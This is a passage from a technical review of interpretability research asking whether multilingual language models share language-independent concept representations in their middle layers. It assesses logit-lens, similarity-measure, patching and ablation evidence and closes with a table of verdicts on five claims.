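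The logit lens provides a second line of evidence. It takes the step that normally turns the final activation into next-token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer, to show which words are most probable at that point. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), used it on Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" for the model to translate.

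In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave close to uniform probabilities in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, it gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The results were similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

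Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers hold concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, though the result could also mean that Llama-2 translates everything into English first. Their main reason is that the activations at these layers were only about 20% as well aligned with the model's token vectors as those vectors were with each other. The lens therefore could not show most of what the activations contained.

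The lens can also make a slight preference for English look very strong. In the largest model, it multiplies activations of length 90 by token vectors with an average length of 1.52. If the activation's cosine with "flower" were 0.03 higher than its cosine with the Chinese word, the lens would make "flower" about 60 times as probable as the Chinese word.

The pattern also appears with ordinary text. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English version of the next word was more probable than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2 did the reverse, favouring Chinese over a range of layers when given English text. BLOOM favoured neither language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM still had a similarity peak, so the peak doesn't depend on an intermediate phase that favours one dominant language.

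Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, measured neighbour overlap instead of cosine similarity. They ran 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean through three 32-layer models, and compared English with each other language using mKNN with five neighbours. The overlap peaked in the middle layers, which they interpret as a sign of shared, language-independent processing. Dutch and Italian, which are closer to English, overlapped with it more than Japanese and Korean did.

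### Measure, offset and chance level

The peak passes the first check fairly well, because it appears with several measures that ignore different things. But a shared offset could explain part of it. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 24-layer models from scratch on English and Finnish. Each learned from 200 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 5% were translated sentence pairs.

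In all four models, the cosine similarity of translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and fell after layer 22. Random pairs of English and Finnish sentences followed the same curve. All activations in the middle layers lay in a small region, so the raw curve would have had a plateau there even if no meaning were shared. Translations scored higher than random pairs, but this was also true in an untrained model, perhaps because names have the same tokens in both languages.

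The offset doesn't explain everything. Leino and Tiedemann also used PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the activations. On 20,000 sentence pairs, the PWCCA score rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model. The shuffled comparison is important because CCA has a high chance level. With 20,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of 2,048 dimensions would have typical correlations of about $\sqrt{2{,}048/20{,}000}$, or 0.32.

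The final PWCCA scores were almost the same regardless of the amount of translated text, even for the model that saw no sentence pairs, so the similarity doesn't come from learning to match translations. This result is some of the best evidence that separate bodies of text can lead a model to a common structure. But a few dominant directions could still have raised the score, since PWCCA gives them more weight.

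Separately trained models also become more similar towards the middle, but the effect can be small. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compared three BERT models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese, using about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince*. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a rotation on half of the sentences and measured the correlation on the other half. Relative to untrained models, the correlation was 0.054 at the first layer, peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers, and fell to 0.116 at the last layer.

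The scores appear to rise and then drop modestly, since the last layer scored more than twice as high as the first. They may also understate what the models share, because the researchers had only 825 sentences for fitting each rotation, compared with about 4,000 in the earlier patching experiment between monolingual models.

The researchers needed no rotation to compare translated sentences within a single multilingual BERT model. The correlation between the translations rose until layer 8 and then gradually fell. Correlation without rotation is evidence for shared coordinates, whereas the comparison of separate models could show only shared geometry.

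### Names, topics and sums

Wu and colleagues, like Leino and Tiedemann, compared translations with randomly chosen sentences rather than the matched unrelated sentences described earlier. The margins they found could therefore partly reflect shared topics, lengths or names.

Length and shared spelling are less plausible explanations than topic. Averaging over tokens can produce a length artefact, but Wu et al. and Tezuka and Inoue used only the last token. Names with the same spelling are already similar before the first layer, so they are a poor explanation for a PWCCA score that rises quickly several layers later. Topic is harder to dismiss, because identifying a topic requires information from several words.

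Wu and colleagues used arithmetic to try to separate meaning from wording. In Llama-3, "5+3" was more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, even though the numbers differed. But the second number in each sum was always between 1 and 9, so two sums with the same value must have first numbers within 8 of each other, while the first numbers of two random sums can be much further apart. The model might therefore have represented only the rough size of the first number. A better test would compare "41+7" with "forty-two plus six" and "forty-two plus nine", which have the same first number but different values.

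Tezuka and Inoue's probing result has a different problem. They joined the activations of an English sentence and a foreign one end to end, and trained logistic regression to tell translations from mismatched pairs. It was over 70% accurate in most layers. But logistic regression only adds a score for the first sentence to a score for the second. If the average activations are the same in both groups of pairs, its best weights are all zero. The accuracy therefore suggests that the sentences in the two groups differed in some way other than whether they were paired with their translations.

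### A theory that produces the peak

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why similarity would be highest in the middle layers if languages share their meanings. They use artificial languages whose structure they control completely.

A grammar generates each sentence from the top down. One symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different symbols and rules for the lower ones. A pair of translations starts from the same upper part of the tree, which is then completed separately in each language. The upper part stands in for meaning, and the lower part for vocabulary and surface grammar.

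The best way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation, an exact method for passing evidence through a tree. It uses the tokens read so far to compute how probable each symbol is one level up, then uses those probabilities to do the same for the level above, and so on. Near the top, it starts to work back down, predicting which branch comes next, then the part of that branch, and finally the token.

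With four levels, this takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues describe a theoretical network that carries out one step per layer and keeps each upward result until it is used. The table follows their construction for two languages that differ in the tokens (level 0) and the symbols directly above them (level 1). As a simplification, the network in the table deletes each result as soon as it has used it.

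| Layer | Contents of the activation | Share that concerns common levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | upward result for level 1 | 0 |
| 2 | upward results for levels 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | upward results for levels 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | prediction for level 3, upward results for levels 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | prediction for level 2, upward result for level 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | prediction for level 1 | 0 |
| 7 | prediction for the next token | 0 |

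The last column counts results rather than measuring similarity, but it shows why similarity peaks in the middle layers. Activations there mostly concern the levels that both languages share. The agreement is still incomplete, because choosing the next token also requires language-specific results.

Doshi and colleagues then trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on these languages and measured similarity with information imbalance. This measure finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in language A and looks up that neighbour's rank in language B:

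$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n,\,j_A(n)\big)$$

Here $j_A(n)$ is the nearest neighbour of sentence n in A, and $r_B$ is its rank among the neighbours of n in B. The score is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also near neighbours in B, and about 1 if the neighbours in A and B are unrelated. With the 2,048 sentences in the study, a typical rank of 100 would give about 0.1.

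Similarity peaked in the middle layers of the trained transformers, as the theory predicts, and was higher for languages that shared more levels. Transformers trained on too little data to learn the shared rules showed little similarity at any layer. Two transformers trained separately, each on one language, also had the peak.

The theory supports the shared-concept interpretation because it shows how a model with no instruction to match languages would develop a middle-layer peak, though it assumes the shared upper levels. It shows that common structure is enough to produce a peak, but not whether an offset, shared topics or something else produces part of the peak in natural languages.

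#### Same arrangement, separate directions

In the theoretical network, each language has its own block of dimensions. A result m for language A becomes (m, 0), and the same result for language B becomes (0, m). For example, three sentences with the results (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) have these activations:

| Sentence | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
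| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The distances between sentences are identical in the two languages, so CKA is 1 and the nearest neighbours match perfectly. But the cosine between each sentence and its translation is 0, and a probe trained on A gets only zeros as input from B. If no training text mixes the two languages, the model can predict every token correctly without merging the blocks.

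Mixed-language text changes this. Doshi and colleagues replaced parts of sentences with the equivalent parts in the other language, each with probability ε. To predict what follows, a model has to combine evidence from both languages about the same upper symbol, which is easier if it represents that evidence in the same directions for both. The researchers trained probes for the lowest shared level on one language and applied them unchanged to the other. Without mixed text, the probes didn't transfer well however much data the model had seen. With mixed text, they began to transfer once there was enough data. The amount needed was proportional to 1/ε, so a tenth as much mixing would require about ten times as much text.

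A peak in neighbour overlap, like the one Tezuka and Inoue found, is thus compatible with completely separate directions for each language. Real models probably don't separate languages completely. The artificial languages have no tokens in common, whereas English and Finnish share names, numbers and punctuation, and web pages sometimes mix languages. Doshi and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models fine-tuned on a task in one language could often do it in others. This transfer is direct evidence that languages share some coordinates, because the model learned its readout from only one language.

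#### Subtracting what the previous layer predicts

The theory also makes a prediction that the researchers could test on real models. During the upward phase, each layer adds a more abstract result to a stream that still contains the older, language-specific ones. Removing the older results should therefore make translations look more similar. Doshi and colleagues fitted a linear map W and a constant b that predict each token's activation from the layer before, and kept only the remainder:

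$$r^{(k)}=h^{(k)}-\big(h^{(k-1)}W+b\big)$$

They call this remainder layerwise novelty. At most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two open language models, novelty was more similar between English and Romanian, and between English and Polish, than the raw activations were. The result also held for other language pairs and a third model. Simply subtracting the previous layer's activation worked less consistently.

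In the artificial languages, novelty made translations less similar in the later layers. This also fits the theory, since those layers receive the shared content and add language-specific predictions. The test therefore addresses a problem with every similarity profile in a transformer by separating what a layer adds from what it passes on.

The improvement is less decisive evidence about the exact algorithm, because any model whose middle layers add abstract information to a stream full of surface details should show it, whether or not the model uses belief propagation. The constant b also removes part of the shared offset. A useful comparison would centre the raw activations, remove their largest components, and then measure how much of the advantage remains.

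### Changing the concept and the language separately

*Separating Tongue from Thought* used activation patching to test whether a model uses the representations its languages share. In one experiment, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a source prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and a target prompt to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs.

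| Patched layers | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the language of the answer but not the concept. To change only the concept, the researchers patched the word being translated instead of the last token, replacing its activations from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with "book" in Chinese. Concept and language can therefore vary independently, at least in this task.

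Leino and Tiedemann also found that language is easy to change on its own. They added a vector to the stream at every layer of their English–Finnish models, which made the models continue English stories in almost perfectly fluent Finnish.

#### Does averaging show shared directions?

*Separating Tongue from Thought* then tested whether the concept has the same representation in every language. The paper averaged the activations for "book" over five source prompts, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt. This made the Chinese word for "book" more probable than patching from a single source prompt did. The same happened in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. The paper argues that language-specific representations would have interfered with one another, so the concept must be language-neutral.

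That conclusion is stronger than the result allows. Suppose each language marks "book" along its own direction, $e_1$ to $e_5$, all at right angles, and a later layer adds up the signals along all five. One language alone gives a total of 1. The average contains each direction at one-fifth strength, and the total is

$$5\times\tfrac{1}{5}=1$$

The model would still answer "book", although the languages share no direction. Averaging would also cancel errors specific to one language, such as a second meaning of the German word, so the answer could become more probable. The experiment does show that representations from different languages lead to the same answer without interfering with each other. Separate directions might not produce this result in a model with strongly nonlinear later layers, so the result still favours shared coordinates to some degree.

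Applying a concept's direction from one language while a model processes another has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues steered models with English words as the models processed text in other languages, including Chinese, and the outputs changed as expected. This shows that the model responds to the English direction while processing Chinese, but not that it normally uses that direction for Chinese. A component that usually processes English could be responding to the added vector.

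Erasing a direction would be more informative. A researcher could estimate the direction for "book" from German prompts, remove it from the model's activations on a French prompt, and check whether the model can still translate "livre". The model should fail if the two languages share the direction and succeed if they use separate ones. This test would need the same controls as other ablations.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* tested only simple words and notes that concepts specific to one language may behave differently. An example is the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

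#### Switching off the route into the shared space

Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that carry each language into the shared space. They scored each neuron in the first 20 layers by how much its output moved the stream towards a centre, defined as the average activation for English and the other language at that layer. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons, to zero. The table shows the effect in Llama 3 8B on questions the model had answered well. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

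| Language | F1 before | Change without the top neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Removing these neurons also made translations much harder to distinguish from unrelated sentences in the middle layers. The neurons clearly matter, but it is less clear that they matter because they move languages into a concept space. According to Tezuka and Inoue, Dutch and Italian start out close to English, while Japanese and Korean start farther away. If the neurons moved languages into a concept space, removing them should have harmed Japanese and Korean the most, but it harmed them the least.

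General damage is another possible explanation. The centre is an average of activations, so much of it may be the offset that all inputs share, and the selected neurons may be the ones that produce this offset. Like random directions, random neurons are a weak control. A better control would remove neurons with equally large outputs that don't point towards the centre. Another useful test would be to ask English questions with the Italian neurons switched off. If the English answers got just as bad, the problem would not be a failure to move Italian into the shared space.

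### Does the peak show where concepts are processed?

In Doshi and colleagues' theoretical network, every layer carries out one step of a single computation, and none specialises in concepts. Similarity peaks at layer 3, where the computation reaches the top of the tree. The shared content found there depends on the first two layers, and the last three are needed to turn it into a token.

The position of the peak also depends on the algorithm the model uses. If all sentences have the same tree structure, a network can skip the downward phase and combine all the upward results in one final step. Similarity then peaks at the second-to-last layer. Doshi and colleagues found that transformers trained on the same grammar had a late peak with little mixed-language text and a middle peak with more. The languages shared the same upper levels in both cases, so the move reflects a change in the algorithm.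 Adding layers only stretched the profile.

Patching gives a second reason not to assume that the model works out the concept at the peak layers. In Llama 2 7B, the concept reached the last token at around layers 16 to 20, because later tokens copied it from the word being translated. A similarity profile measured at the last token would rise at those layers even if the model had worked out the concept much earlier at another token. The concept and the output language also don't always arrive in the same order. *Separating Tongue from Thought* cites a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues in which the concept came first.

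In a 2026 blog post, David Noel Ng claims that the layers worth duplicating are those of the shared concept space. Duplicating a layer means running it twice in succession, with no further training. The claim is plausible because a block that refines concepts could benefit from a second pass, whereas a block that turns tokens into concepts would receive concepts the second time instead of tokens.

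But that reasoning only requires the block's inputs and outputs to have a similar format, regardless of how the model represents different languages. This is common in the middle of a transformer because the residual stream changes slowly there. Finding that the blocks worth duplicating are at the same depth as high similarity across languages is therefore weak evidence that the two are connected. A model with 32 layers also has 528 possible blocks of consecutive layers to select from, and some will improve a test score by luck.

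The most direct control is a model trained on only one language. If duplicating the same middle layers helps that model just as much, the benefit doesn't depend on a space shared between languages. In a multilingual model, a researcher could compare blocks of layers that have equal length and change the residual stream by similar amounts but differ in cross-lingual similarity. The researcher should choose the blocks on one set of tasks and test them on another.

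### The five claims

The verdicts below apply to concepts in the middle layers of a single multilingual model.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activations in both languages contain the information | Patches from prompts in other languages produce the correct word, and PWCCA is well above its shuffled and untrained levels | Well supported for simple words |
| 2. Both languages have the same geometry | Neighbour overlap peaks in the middle layers, and subtracting what the previous layer predicts increases similarity | Supported in part; agreement is incomplete, and no baseline matched for topic and names has tested it |
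| 3. Both languages use the same coordinates | Skills learned in one language often transfer to others, and multilingual BERT needs no rotation | Probably true in part; averaging and steering could also work with separate directions, and erasure would be a better test |
| 4. The model uses the information in the same way in both languages | Patches change the concept and the output language separately | Supported for translating single words; open for reasoning and for concepts specific to one language |
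| 5. The layers at the peak do the work | Similarity is highest there | Not established; a computation spread over the whole depth produces the same peak |
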